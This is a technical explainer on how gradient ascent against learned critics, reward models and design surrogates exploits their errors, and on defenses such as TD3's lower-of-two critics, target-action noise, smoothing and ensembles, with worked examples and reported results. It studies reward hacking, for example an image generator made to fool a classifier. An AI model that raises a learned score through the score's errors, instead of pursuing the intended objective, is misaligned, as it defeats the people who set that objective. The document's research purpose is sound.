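# Robust, smooth and ensembled evaluators: can the gradient of a learned critic or reward model be trusted?

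## Training a policy by following the gradient of a learned score

A learned evaluator is a function, usually a neural network, that takes an action, an image, a text or an engineering design and returns a score. Engineers don't write its formula by hand but fit it to data, such as records of past rewards, people's choices between two images, or laboratory measurements. Many machine-learning systems then improve by gradient ascent on the score. An algorithm computes how small changes to the system would affect the score, takes a small step in the direction that raises it fastest, and repeats. The score is meant to estimate an intended objective, such as the reward a robot will actually collect or how strongly people will actually prefer an image.

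This works as long as changes that raise the evaluator's score also improve performance on the intended objective. When they don't, training raises the score through the evaluator's errors, which researchers call exploitation or reward hacking. Researchers have proposed many defenses, including paired critics, large ensembles, limits on how steeply the score can change, and adversarial training (training on inputs perturbed to do the most harm). Judging these defenses requires knowing how the gradient reaches the system being trained and where it leads when the evaluator is wrong.

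### Actor, critic and return

The best-studied case comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Take a simulated robot learning to walk. At each moment it is in a state s (joint angles, speeds) and applies an action a (a list of motor torques). The simulator then returns a reward r, which is a single number, and the next state s′. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

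R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, J.

Actor-critic methods use two networks. The actor is the policy, a function a = μ(s) with adjustable parameters θ. The critic, Q̂(s,a), estimates Q(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. With a handful of discrete actions, a program can score each one and take the best, but finding the best continuous action, such as a torque, would require a global search at every step. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Silver, Lever and colleagues, 2014) proposed avoiding this search by adjusting the actor slightly in the direction that increases the critic's score.

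Their deterministic policy gradient theorem has the form of a chain rule. A change in θ changes the action, and the change in the action changes the score. Up to a constant factor,

∂J/∂θ = average over visited states of (∂a/∂θ) × (∂Q/∂a), at a = μ(s).

The factor ∂a/∂θ comes from the actor and measures how each parameter affects each component of the action. The factor ∂Q/∂a is the action-gradient, the slope of the score with respect to the action. If raising one parameter by 0.01 raises a knee torque by 0.02, and the score rises by 3 per unit of torque, the step adds 0.06 to the score.

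Surprisingly, the theorem's formula has no term for how changing the policy changes the states it visits. Silver and colleagues proved that none is needed. Before their paper, researchers had believed that such a gradient did not exist, or that computing it required a model of the environment. The formula averages only over states, not actions, so it can need fewer samples when actions have many components. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) still gives the same pair of updates, regression for the critic and gradient ascent for the actor.

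Policy-gradient methods for randomized policies try random actions and make the high-scoring ones more probable, so they need only the critic's score for each action. The deterministic method instead needs the slope of the score, meaning how the score changes as the action changes. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (D'Oro and Jaśkowski, 2020) points out that the critic's value itself plays no part in improving a deterministic policy or in choosing its actions. Yet the usual training procedure fits the value and does nothing directly to make the slope accurate.

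All of this holds for the true Q, which is unknown. The algorithm uses an estimate, Q̂, and Silver and colleagues warned that the resulting update may not follow the true gradient or even point uphill. The evaluator's value error is its difference from the intended objective. The slope of that difference is the gradient error, which is the error that affects the actor's update.

### Where the critic's scores come from

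A critic could learn from complete returns, but these arrive late and vary a great deal from run to run. Most algorithms bootstrap instead. They train the critic towards a target that contains one of its own estimates:

y = r + γQ̂(s′, μ(s′))

Only r comes from the environment. The rest of the target is the current estimate of future rewards, usually computed with a slowly updated copy of the critic so that the target doesn't shift at every step.

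*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows that a bootstrapped critic approximates the expected return minus the discounted sum of all future fitting errors. With γ = 0.99, a steady error of 0.1 per step can add up to 10. The paper also describes a feedback loop. If the critic scores a poor action too highly, the next update pushes the actor further towards that action. Because the critic's training target uses the action the actor chooses, the inflated score then feeds into the critic's next update.

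The data determine how long such a loop can run. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish online learning, in which the policy learns from experience it has just gathered, from off-policy learning, in which a replay buffer also keeps the experience of earlier policies. In both, collection continues during training. A false peak in the critic should therefore be short-lived, because the actor tries the actions there and the critic learns from the low rewards they actually receive. Offline reinforcement learning has no such correction, because the dataset is collected once, perhaps with an unknown policy, and there is no interaction with the environment during training. For example, hospital records contain no outcome for a dose that no doctor gave, but the critic will still estimate a value for it.

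### The same chain in image generators and engineering design

If the reward is a differentiable function of the action, the algorithm can follow its gradient directly and needs no critic, according to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Engineers fine-tune many image generators this way. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at each of, say, fifty steps. A reward model, a network trained on human or synthetic preferences, scores the finished picture. For one widely used reward model, Human Preference Score v2, annotators saw two images for the same prompt and marked the better one.

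*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) also backpropagates the reward's gradient, here through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. This method raised a learned aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement learning algorithm that used only the scores.

They also wrote out the correspondence with the deterministic policy gradient in full. The state is the half-finished image together with the time step and the prompt, the action is the noise that the network predicts, and the reward comes at the last step. Using this formulation, they trained a critic and followed its action-gradient. This worked better than differentiating through the whole sampling chain, but worse than their less compute-intensive variants, which differentiate through only the last step. The critic estimated returns poorly for the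 early, noisy steps.

Some feedback, such as the output of a physics simulator, has no usable gradient. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that direct backpropagation then requires a learned, differentiable substitute, even when accurate feedback is available.

Design optimization is simpler still. An engineer has a table of past designs and their measured quality, fits a surrogate f̂ to it, and moves a design x uphill:

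x ← x + η∇f̂(x),

where η is the step size. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, treat proteins, robot bodies and superconducting materials in this way, with fifty steps of ascent per design. There is no policy here. The design itself is what moves, so the chain loses its first link and the surrogate's slope acts on the result directly.

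| | Critic | Reward model | Design surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | the actor's parameters | the generator's parameters | the design |
| Input to the evaluator | state and action | prompt and output | design |
| Source of its training signal | rewards plus its own later estimates | human or synthetic preferences | past measurements |
| Intended objective | true return | true preference | true quality of the design |
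| Fresh data during optimization | yes, except offline | usually none | none in the offline setting |

### Why the optimizer ends up where data are scarce

Training data constrain a fitted function only near the data points, and realistic inputs fill very little of the input space. Most arrays of pixel values look like static, and most strings of amino acids make no useful protein. The thin region that contains realistic inputs is called the data manifold. Outside it, the training data determine neither the evaluator's score nor its gradient, and surrogates often predict erratically, according to *ROOT* (2025).

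Even if an evaluator's errors average zero over the whole space, gradient ascent can end at a design whose score is far too high. Ascent moves away from regions where the evaluator scores too low, so those errors at most make it miss a good design, but it moves toward regions where the evaluator scores too high. Trabucco and colleagues give this as the reason why ascent on a surrogate tends to end at poor or invalid designs. *Beyond the training set* (2023) treats it as a distribution shift caused by the search itself, because the search returns designs from a different distribution than the one the surrogate was trained on.

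Fu and Levine (2021), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, call the results adversarial inputs, after the tiny perturbations that make an image classifier change its answer. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, draw the same comparison for image rewards. In one experiment, Clark and colleagues prompted an image generator for a mouse and rewarded it whenever a standard classifier labelled the picture a cat. The generator largely kept the mouse's shape and gave it cat-like texture. Following the gradient therefore led to a picture that the classifier labelled a cat, although anyone looking at it could see that it wasn't one.

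Ordinary rewards produce a less obvious failure. When Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic rating with prompts naming common animals, the pictures, judged by eye, at first improved and then collapsed into near-copies of one another, all with high scores. To measure such a decline, experimenters need a gold reward, a stronger or independent score that stands in for the intended objective. They plot it against the amount of optimization to get an overoptimization curve.

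### An example in two dimensions

Two dimensions are enough to produce an improvement followed by a decline, with every quantity in the open. Take a single state and an action with two components, and let the intended objective be

J = a₁ − a₁²/2 − a₂²/2.

The best action is (1, 0), where J = 0.5. The evaluator has J right except for a spurious term:

Q̂ = J + 2a₂.

The evaluator is exact on the line a₂ = 0, which represents the data manifold, so if every training example lay on that line, no amount of such data would reveal the fault.

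At the origin, both functions equal zero, so the evaluator has no value error. The true gradient is (1, 0) and the evaluator's is (1, 2). The cosine of the angle between them is 1/√5, about 0.45, so the angle is about 63 degrees. Because this is less than 90 degrees, a small enough first step along the evaluator's gradient also raises J.

At any other point the evaluator's gradient is (1 − a₁, 2 − a₂), which points at the evaluator's peak, (1, 2). Gradient ascent with small steps therefore moves the action along the line (s, 2s), with s increasing from 0 towards 1. Along this line, J = s − 2.5s² and Q̂ = 5s − 2.5s².

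| s | Action | Evaluator's score | Intended objective J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | (0.4, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | (0.6, 1.2) | 2.1 | −0.3 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 2.5 | −1.5 |

J peaks at 0.1, a fifth of its value at the best action. At that point the true gradient, (0.8, −0.4), is perpendicular to the evaluator's, (0.8, 1.6), and every further step up the evaluator's gradient lowers J. By s = 0.4, J is back to its starting value. The decline can't be detected from the evaluator's score, which rises throughout at a decreasing rate.

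The example freezes the evaluator, as offline training and most reward fine-tuning do in practice, and assumes a uniform gradient error, which no real network would have. These simplifications make the effect of a remedy easy to see. With a step size of 0.1, five steps bring the action to s = 0.41, where J has just dropped below zero. With half the step size, five steps bring it only to s = 0.23, where J is still close to its peak. The slower run looks better at that point, but it is following the same line toward the same final J of −1.5. Halving the evaluator's score everywhere would have the same effect as halving the step size, and capping its steepness may do no more than that. Shrinking the spurious term from 2 to 0.5, however, changes the direction of the line, and the run ends at (1, 0.5) with J = 0.375. The question for any hardened evaluator is therefore whether it changes the path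 or only the speed along it.

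## Why an accurate score can have a misleading gradient

Training makes a critic's scores accurate, but the actor uses only their slope. To find out what that mismatch costs, let e(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Q(s,a) be the value error. The algorithm puts Q̂ where the deterministic policy gradient theorem has Q. Subtracting the correct update from the actual one, over the same visited states, leaves

error in the update = average of (∂a/∂θ) × (∂e/∂a).

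The policy's Jacobian, ∂a/∂θ, multiplies the slope of the critic's error e, not e itself. A critic that overrates every action in some state by 1,000 therefore still gives the actor the right direction there. A critic that is almost exactly right may give the wrong direction if its small error changes quickly from one action to the next. D'Oro and Jaśkowski train critics on their gradients for this reason, and they relate the error of the policy gradient to the same slope.

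An offset that is the same for every action in a state can still distort the gradient indirectly, because the critic's training target for one state includes its score for the next. If the critic overrates some next states more than others, the actions that lead to them look better than they are. The error in the current state then varies with the action, which changes the slope of the score.

Control theorists have mostly studied errors in the model of the system and taken the gradient of the value function as known. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (Qi, 2025) treats error in this gradient as a separate uncertainty. The gradient here is with respect to the state, not the action. In the paper's game, an adversary can disturb the system and also shift the gradient by any vector up to a fixed length. For small shifts, the worst-case rate of cost rises by that length times the size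 of the system's drift, adjusted for the adversary's other disturbance, so the same gradient error raises the rate more when the system is moving fast.

### A ripple that reverses the slope

Suppose the true return rises steadily with a one-dimensional action, Q = 0.5a, and the critic adds a small ripple:

Q̂ = 0.5a + 0.01 sin(100a).

The critic is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope is 0.5 + cos(100a), because differentiating the ripple in its error multiplies the ripple's height by 100. The slope swings between 1.5 and −0.5 and has the wrong sign for a third of all actions. An actor that starts at a = 0 and takes small steps stops at the first false peak, a = 0.021, and gains about 0.01 in true return. It would have gained 0.5 if it had reached a = 1. An actor that starts at a = 0.03 moves backwards to the same peak.

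Checking the critic's values at the training points may not reveal the ripple. The ripple is zero at every multiple of π/100, so the critic could exactly fit 32 training actions spaced 0.031 apart, while its slope at those points alternates between 1.5 and −0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias (2024), in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, note more generally that a function can match any finite number of samples exactly and have arbitrary gradients at each. They called it an open problem whether the leading algorithms get the gradients right.

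It is harder to say how much real critics ripple. In *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, Na and Lee (2026) used a task with one state and an action between −1 and 1. The reward is 1 if the action lies within a narrow interval around 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They trained a critic with DDPG, the standard neural-network version of the deterministic method, and plotted its score and slope. Both varied irregularly across the action range. This is a single toy critic judged from a plot, and the task is unusual because the true return is flat almost everywhere. Even a critic with a perfect gradient would give the actor no direction from most starting points. Na and Lee therefore change the objective by averaging over Gaussian noise in the action, rather than trying to make the critic's slope more exact.

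### What smoothness guarantees

The ripple does its damage because its slope changes so quickly. A limit on that rate of change, the curvature e″, connects value error to gradient error. Suppose |e| never exceeds E, |e″| never exceeds M, and e has slope m > 0 at some action a. Within a distance h of a, the slope can drop by at most Mh, so between a − h and a + h the error must rise by at least 2mh − Mh². But it can't rise by more than 2E, because it stays between −E and E. Therefore

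m ≤ E/h + Mh/2.

The choice h = √(2E/M) makes the right-hand side as small as possible. A negative slope obeys the same limit, and the result is the Landau–Hadamard inequality on the whole line:

sup|e′| ≤ √(2 · sup|e| · sup|e″|),

where sup stands for the largest value over all actions. With a value error of 0.01 and a curvature of at most 1, the gradient error can't exceed 0.14. With a curvature of 100, which is the ripple's, the limit is 1.41, and the ripple's slope does reach 1. If the true slope is 0.5, the inequality guarantees the right sign only for curvatures below 12.5.

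When an action has several components, the inequality holds along every straight line through the action space, so it limits the length of the whole gradient error. Adding an error of length 0.14 to a true gradient of length 0.5 changes its direction by at most about 16 degrees.

Accurate values therefore guarantee an accurate gradient if the error is smooth and the values are accurate over a wide enough range on both sides of the action. The error's curvature combines that of the critic with that of the true return, so even a very smooth critic has no guarantee if the return changes abruptly. The range matters too. Suppose the data show that the critic is accurate to within 0.01, but only up to 0.02 from the current action. Even with an error curvature of 1, the bound on the gradient error is then 0.01/0.02 + 0.02/2 = 0.51, which is enough to reverse a slope of 0.5.

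The guarantee does not hold away from the data. The spurious term 2a₂ in the earlier two-dimensional example has no curvature, so requiring more smoothness would not remove it. It misleads the actor because the value error grows without limit as the action moves away from the line of training data.

A slope bound is a weaker guarantee than smoothness. The rippled critic satisfies a bound of 1.5 even though it has false peaks. Dividing its score by three would bring it under a bound of 0.5 but leave every false peak in the same place.

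Saglam and Kalogerias avoid the critic's curvature by not differentiating the critic. Their algorithm compares the score of the actor's action with the score of a randomly shifted one, and divides the difference by the scale of the shift, μ. They prove that the error of the resulting policy gradient is at most a constant times

ε/μ + Gμ,

where ε is the typical value error at the shifted actions and G limits how fast the slope of the true return changes. (The constant grows with the square root of the number of action components.) The trade-off has the same form as E/h + Mh/2. A short step magnifies value errors and a long step blurs the true slope. On the rippled critic, a fixed step of 0.1 gives an estimated slope between 0.3 and 0.7, always with the right sign. The smoothness requirement now falls on the true return alone, but the need for accurate values around the actor's action remains.

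### A correct slope that leads to a minor peak

A wrong local direction is only one way for ascent to fail. The actor can also follow a correct slope to a local optimum, a peak lower than others. Better gradients don't help there, because the correct gradient is zero. The actor can also climb to a false peak far from the data, where the score is high but the return isn't.

Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, built tasks with many local optima. One is a restricted version of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with three joint torques. Torque combinations take effect only if they fall inside randomly placed spheres in the action space, and any other choice produces zero torque for 0.008 seconds. Good actions therefore lie far apart, and an actor that has settled in one sphere may have no uphill path to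 a better one.

Their remedy adds further actors one at a time. If the first actor has settled on an action a†, a surrogate score raises everything worse to the same level:

Ψ(s,a) = max{Q̂(s,a), Q̂(s,a†)}.

Suppose a critic has peaks of height 3, 5 and 8, and an actor is stuck at 5. The surrogate raises every score below 5 to 5, which removes the peak at 3 and leaves only the peak at 8 above this flat floor. A second actor climbs this surrogate, a third climbs one whose floor is the best score so far, and the agent takes the proposed action that the critic scores highest. Jain and colleagues prove that the number of local optima never increases from one surrogate to the next. However, an actor on the flat floor gets no gradient, so in practice they fit a network to each surrogate and follow the network's gradient instead.

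Across seven tasks with ten random seeds each, this method beat a single actor, a group of independently trained actors, and random sampling around one actor's choice. The clearest evidence came from removing the extra actors from a fully trained agent while keeping its critic. Performance fell well below that of the full agent, so the single actor had failed to find the good actions that the critic already scored highly. Extra actors slow inference. In one comparison, inference time rose from 0.062 to 0.122 seconds, while the return rose from about 1,108 to 3,517. On the ordinary, unrestricted robots, the extra actors did not improve performance because a single actor already did well.

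Jain and colleagues also removed their base algorithm's averaging over nearby actions, and this was one of the changes that mattered most. In these tasks neighbouring actions can have very different returns, and where they do, the smoothness argument gives no protection.

The method searches more thoroughly for high scores but does not correct the critic's errors. That is reasonable online, where new experience corrects false peaks, but on a fixed dataset a more thorough search could just as well find a false peak.

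### Gradients taken away from the data

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports an offline experiment that produced such peaks, in which every method used the same critic. The experiment uses flow policies, which turn random noise into an action in ten small steps, much as a diffusion model produces a picture. The policy learns only to imitate the dataset. When the robot acts, the algorithm adds the critic's gradient to each step, which steers the action towards higher scores without changing any weights.

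The main choice is where to evaluate that gradient. An earlier method, QFQL, evaluates it at the unfinished action, although the critic was trained only on finished ones. A second option is to differentiate through all the remaining steps, which is principled but takes a lot of computation and is very sensitive to noise. Zhou and colleagues propose Q-Guided Flow (QGF), which estimates the finished action by extrapolating from the unfinished one in a single straight step, then evaluates the critic's gradient at that estimate.

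Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 20 simulated robot-manipulation tasks from the benchmark OGBench, with ten random seeds per task and datasets of 100 million transitions. The policy chose five consecutive actions at a time, which made the action space large. They trained the critic with implicit Q-learning, which fits values using only actions in the dataset, and tuned the strength of the guidance separately for each method and group of tasks. The table gives the average percentage success rate over the five tasks in each group.

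| Tasks | Gradient at the unfinished action (QFQL) | Gradient through all remaining steps | Gradient at the estimated finished action (QGF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 50.3 | 60.7 | 70.1 |
| Four cubes | 3.9 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 33.9 | 18.3 | 47.6 |
| Scene | 86.9 | 68.3 | 87.0 |

QGF clearly beat QFQL on the three cubes and the puzzle, and the two tied on the scene tasks. Yet the critic scored QFQL's actions higher than QGF's, and higher even than those from best-of-N sampling, in which the policy proposes several actions and the algorithm keeps the one with the highest score. QFQL's actions also lay farthest from their nearest neighbors in the dataset. Higher scores with lower success are a sign of exploitation, and the distances suggest that it happened far from the actions in the dataset.

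Distance from the data may not be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the critic is exact everywhere, yet its gradient at the unfinished action still leads to the wrong result. That gradient measures how moving the unfinished action changes its own score, which differs from how the move changes the score of the finished action. They also tried a critic trained on unfinished actions, so that those inputs were familiar. It averaged about 42 per cent over the four groups, against 44 for QFQL and 53 for QGF. Noise also matters. Differentiating through all the remaining steps uses the critic only at finished actions, yet this method averaged 39 per cent. QGF's gradient kept its direction best when the unfinished action was shifted slightly at random.

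The gradient at unfinished actions sometimes won. In a separate set of 25 tasks in which the robot had to reach specified goals, QFQL won on the easiest group and QGF won on the harder ones.

Best-of-N sampling uses the critic's values but not its gradient. With 16 proposals it slightly outperformed QGF, though it used far more compute, so the critic's ranking of actions close to the data was evidently useful. The critic's quality mattered more than that of the policy it steered. Cutting the critic's training data to a half or a quarter lowered success on some tasks, while the same cut to the imitation policy's data made little difference. Strengthening QGF's guidance raised success on most tasks at first, but too much guidance pushed the actions off the data and lowered success.

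## Using the lower of two critics and averaging over nearby actions

In 2018 Fujimoto and colleagues proposed TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient), a revision of DDPG meant to stop critics from overrating actions. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their scores in the training target. It also adds random noise to the action in that target and updates the actor half as often as the critics. The actor's update still follows the gradient of a single critic with respect to the action, as in DDPG, so better critic scores may help the actor less than they seem to.

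### Why picking high scores inflates them

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and a critic scores each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The critic is right on average about each action, but the highest of the ten scores averages 1.54, because taking the maximum favors positive errors. If that maximum is used in a training target, the estimated value of the preceding state also becomes too high, and further updates spread the error to earlier states.

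An actor that takes small gradient steps never compares all the actions, so it was less clear that the same thing would happen to it. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that it does, under mild conditions. Compare two small steps of equal length, one along the critic's gradient and one along the true gradient. The critic's step gains the most score, and the true step gains the most return. If the critic doesn't underrate the true step on average, then

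score of the critic's step ≥ score of the true step ≥ return of the true step ≥ return of the critic's step.

The critic therefore overrates the policy that its gradient produces. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the evaluator's score is exact at the origin. A step of length 0.1 from there along its gradient reaches a point that it scores at 0.22, although the true value is 0.04.

### The lower of two critics

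Double Q-learning, an older remedy for overestimation, uses one critic to choose an action and another to score it. Fujimoto and colleagues tried this with two actors, each trained to maximize its own critic's score. To compute the training targets, they had the other critic score each actor's actions. Overestimation fell but did not disappear, because the critics learned from the same replay buffer and from each other's scores, so their errors were not independent. Kuznetsov (2023), in *Adapting Double Q-Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, combined two such actors into one randomized policy and expected the bias to vanish, but some remained in preliminary experiments on two simulated robots.

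TD3 uses a single actor and gives both critics the same target:

y = r + γ min(Q̂₁(s′,a′), Q̂₂(s′,a′)).

The actor is trained to maximize Q̂₁, so Q̂₁ probably overestimates the value of the actions the actor chooses. If the target uses the minimum of the two critics, Q̂₂ can lower it but never raise it above what Q̂₁ alone would give. *ADDQ* (2025) likewise reports that scoring with a second critic is not enough in continuous control, and that taking the minimum greatly improves performance.

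The size of the correction depends on how far the critics' errors differ. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors at the target action, both normal with mean zero, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them:

min(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ + e₂)/2 − |e₁ − e₂|/2.

The average has mean zero. The difference e₁ − e₂ has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)), and the mean absolute value of a zero-mean normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Hence

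E[min(e₁, e₂)] = −σ√((1 − ρ)/π).

If the two critics' errors are independent, the minimum has a bias of −0.56σ. If the same bias entered every target, it would add up to about −56σ with γ = 0.99. In practice, the actor tends to choose actions that Q̂₁ overrates, which offsets some of this negative bias. If Q̂₁ overrates the chosen action by σ on average while Q̂₂ is unbiased and independent, the bias of the minimum is only −0.2σ.

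The correction works much less well when both critics overrate the same action:

| Correlation of the errors | Bias of the minimum, both critics unbiased | Bias of the minimum, both overrating the action by σ on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.56σ | +0.44σ |
| 0.5 | −0.40σ | +0.60σ |
| 0.9 | −0.18σ | +0.82σ |
| 0.99 | −0.06σ | +0.94σ |
| 1 | 0 | +σ |

TD3's training procedure tends to make the critics agree. Fujimoto and colleagues' convergence proof for critics stored as lookup tables relies on this. Each update moves both tables the same fraction α of the way towards the same target, so the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − α. With α = 0.1, half a per cent of the gap is left after 50 updates. Neural networks start from different random weights and fit their targets imperfectly, so some disagreement remains, but no term in the training loss preserves it. Some later algorithms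 take the minimum over many critics, which enlarges the correction but does not remove the problem of shared errors.

### The actor still climbs one critic

The minimum appears only in the critics' target, and the actor follows the action-gradient of Q̂₁ alone. If Q̂₁ has a false peak at some action in state s′ and Q̂₂ does not, the minimum keeps the inflated score from spreading to earlier states. But the peak stays in Q̂₁, and the actor keeps climbing it in s′ until the agent tries the action and the critic learns from the result.

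Taking the minimum can still change the direction of the gradient indirectly. Suppose one action leads to a state where the critics' errors are independent with standard deviation 0.1, and another leads to a state where the standard deviation is 1. The minimum lowers the first action's target by about 0.06 on average and the second's by about 0.56. After training on these targets, Q̂₁ slopes more towards the first action, because the critics agree more about the state it leads to. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this preference for states with low-variance estimates as a secondary benefit that makes policy updates safer. The preference helps when disagreement reflects real error. If the critics disagree equally everywhere, all the scores fall by the same amount and the gradient's direction doesn't change.

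### Noise in the target action

A deterministic actor can settle on a narrow peak in the critic, and the target then carries the height of that peak back to earlier states. TD3 therefore shifts the target action at random:

a′ = μ(s′) + ε,

where ε is normal noise with standard deviation 0.2, clipped to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Each target uses a single draw, but over many updates the critics fit the average score of the actions around μ(s′). (Slowly updated copies of the actor and critics compute the whole target.)

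Averaging acts very differently on narrow and broad features. Normal noise of standard deviation σ multiplies the height of a sine wave sin(ka) by exp(−k²σ²/2), and it multiplies the height of a bell-shaped bump of width w by w/√(w² + σ²). (The width is the bump's own standard deviation.) With TD3's settings and a single action component, this gives:

| Feature of the critic's score | Height left after averaging |
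|---|---|
| The earlier ripple, 0.01 sin(100a) | about 1% |
| Bump of width 0.02 | 10% |
| Bump of width 1 | 98% |
| Constant false slope, such as 2a₂ | 100% |

Averaging leaves the false slope unchanged because the noise has zero mean, so upward and downward shifts cancel. It also lowers a real peak as much as a false one of the same shape. If an action earns a high return only within 0.02 of the right torque, averaging removes nine-tenths of that return from the target too.

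Only the next action receives noise. If an episode ended after one action, the target would be the reward alone and the smoothing would have no effect. In longer episodes it stops narrow errors from travelling backwards, but Q̂₁ can still ripple in the current action, and the actor differentiates Q̂₁ exactly where it stands. *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018), which appeared at about the same time, instead defines a value that averages over the current action as well:

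Q̃(s,a) = average of Q(s,ã) over normally distributed ã around a.

Its slope is the slope of the average, which removes narrow ripples from the actor's own signal.

### Updating the actor less often

Fujimoto and colleagues based the case for delay on an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in which they varied how fast the copies that supply the targets followed the trained critics. With a fixed policy, the estimated values settled at similar levels at every speed. When the actor was also learning, feedback between actor and critic made the estimates diverge if the copies moved fast.

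TD3 therefore updates the actor and the copies once for every two critic updates, so that the critics can reduce their error before the actor changes. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, a longer delay would reduce the accumulated error further but leave the actor too few updates to learn well. The delay can change what the actor's updates are, because the critics improve between them. With a frozen evaluator, the actor would make the same updates, only more slowly.

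### TD3's measurements

To measure the bias, Fujimoto and colleagues averaged DDPG's scores over 10,000 states on Hopper and on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. They compared each average with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes that started in states from the replay buffer. In the plots, DDPG clearly overestimated returns, and did so much less when the target used the lower of two critics' scores.

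They then removed each change in turn. The table gives average returns near the end of training, over ten runs of a million steps.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without target noise | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Without the delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
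| Only the minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| None of the three | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |

Removing the minimum over the two critics from TD3 cut its return by four-fifths on Ant, a four-legged robot, but slightly raised it on HalfCheetah, a running robot. Adding noise to the target action mattered mainly on Hopper. Double Q-learning with two actors reached a return of 2,446 on Ant, well above TD3 without the minimum and well below full TD3.

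Some of TD3's advantage over the original DDPG came from a different architecture and different training settings, which raised the return on HalfCheetah from 3,163 to 8,401 even without these changes. The experiments measured scores and returns but never compared the critic's action-gradient with the true one, so they can't show whether the higher returns came from better gradient directions within a state or from less inflation passing between states.

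### What underestimation costs

Fujimoto and colleagues accepted some underestimation because the actor avoids underrated actions, so errors in those actions' values spread less. The usual view, still given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that underestimation may slow improvement, whereas overestimation can drive the actor towards rewards that don't exist.

The argument is weaker when the actor itself is trained to maximize the minimum of the two critics, as in standard Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains a randomized policy and rewards it for staying random. At each action, the gradient of the minimum is the gradient of whichever critic gives the lower value. Suppose the true return is 0.5a and the critics' errors are opposite, so that Q̂₁ = 1.5a and Q̂₂ = −0.5a. Their average equals the true return, but their minimum rises up to a = 0 and falls after it. The actor therefore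 stops at a = 0, where the critics agree, even though the true return keeps increasing with a.

*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) calls the resulting behavior pessimistic underexploration. The policy concentrates around a false maximum of the lower score and stops trying the distant actions that would expose the mistake. With two critics, the standard deviation of the scores is half the distance between them, so the minimum equals the average minus one standard deviation. The paper's algorithm keeps a pessimistic score for training but explores in the direction that raises the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The agent then tries overrated actions, and the results correct the critic.

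Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, found a related problem when they shrank SAC's actor to 32, 5 and 1 per cent of its usual weights and left the critics unchanged. Small actors take less computation to run on a robot. On the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated control tasks, returns fell as the actors shrank, and the critics overfitted more. The data caused part of the problem. A full-sized actor did worse when it learned from experience a smaller one had collected, and the smallest actor generally did better with experience from a full-sized one.

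Replacing the minimum of the two critics with their average, or even their maximum, recovered much of the loss. On one hopping task, a small actor trained this way sometimes outperformed the full-sized actor trained with the minimum. The average also helped when the experimenters hid two-thirds of the actor's inputs. Several ways of regularizing the critics raised their scores too, but did little to improve returns.

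Mastikhina and colleagues attribute the damage to underestimation. Their direct evidence is that critics gave lower scores when paired with small actors than with full-sized ones. But a critic should score a worse policy lower, so that comparison alone doesn't establish a bias. The gain from dropping the minimum is better evidence, but the mechanism remains unclear because the change affected both the critics' target and the actor's objective. Most of the experiments used SAC with default settings, and the gains were smaller when the agents learned from images.

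Other results don't support dropping the minimum everywhere. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoid robots in thousands of parallel environments and found that the minimum generally beat the average. They note that the average did better in earlier work, but those networks used layer normalization, which rescales each layer's activity, and theirs did not. They recommend tuning the choice for each task. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) found no harm from the minimum on 20 Atari games. Those games have discrete actions, so there is no action-gradient and the result concerns only the level of the scores.

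### Smoothing the actor's own objective

Soft DDPG, the algorithm that Na and Lee proposed in 2026, averages over nearby actions in the actor's update as well as in the critic's target. It estimates the slope without differentiating the critic. In each state it draws standard normal noise w, scores the shifted action μ(s) + σw, and follows

average of (∂a/∂θ) × (w/σ) × Q̂(s, μ(s) + σw).

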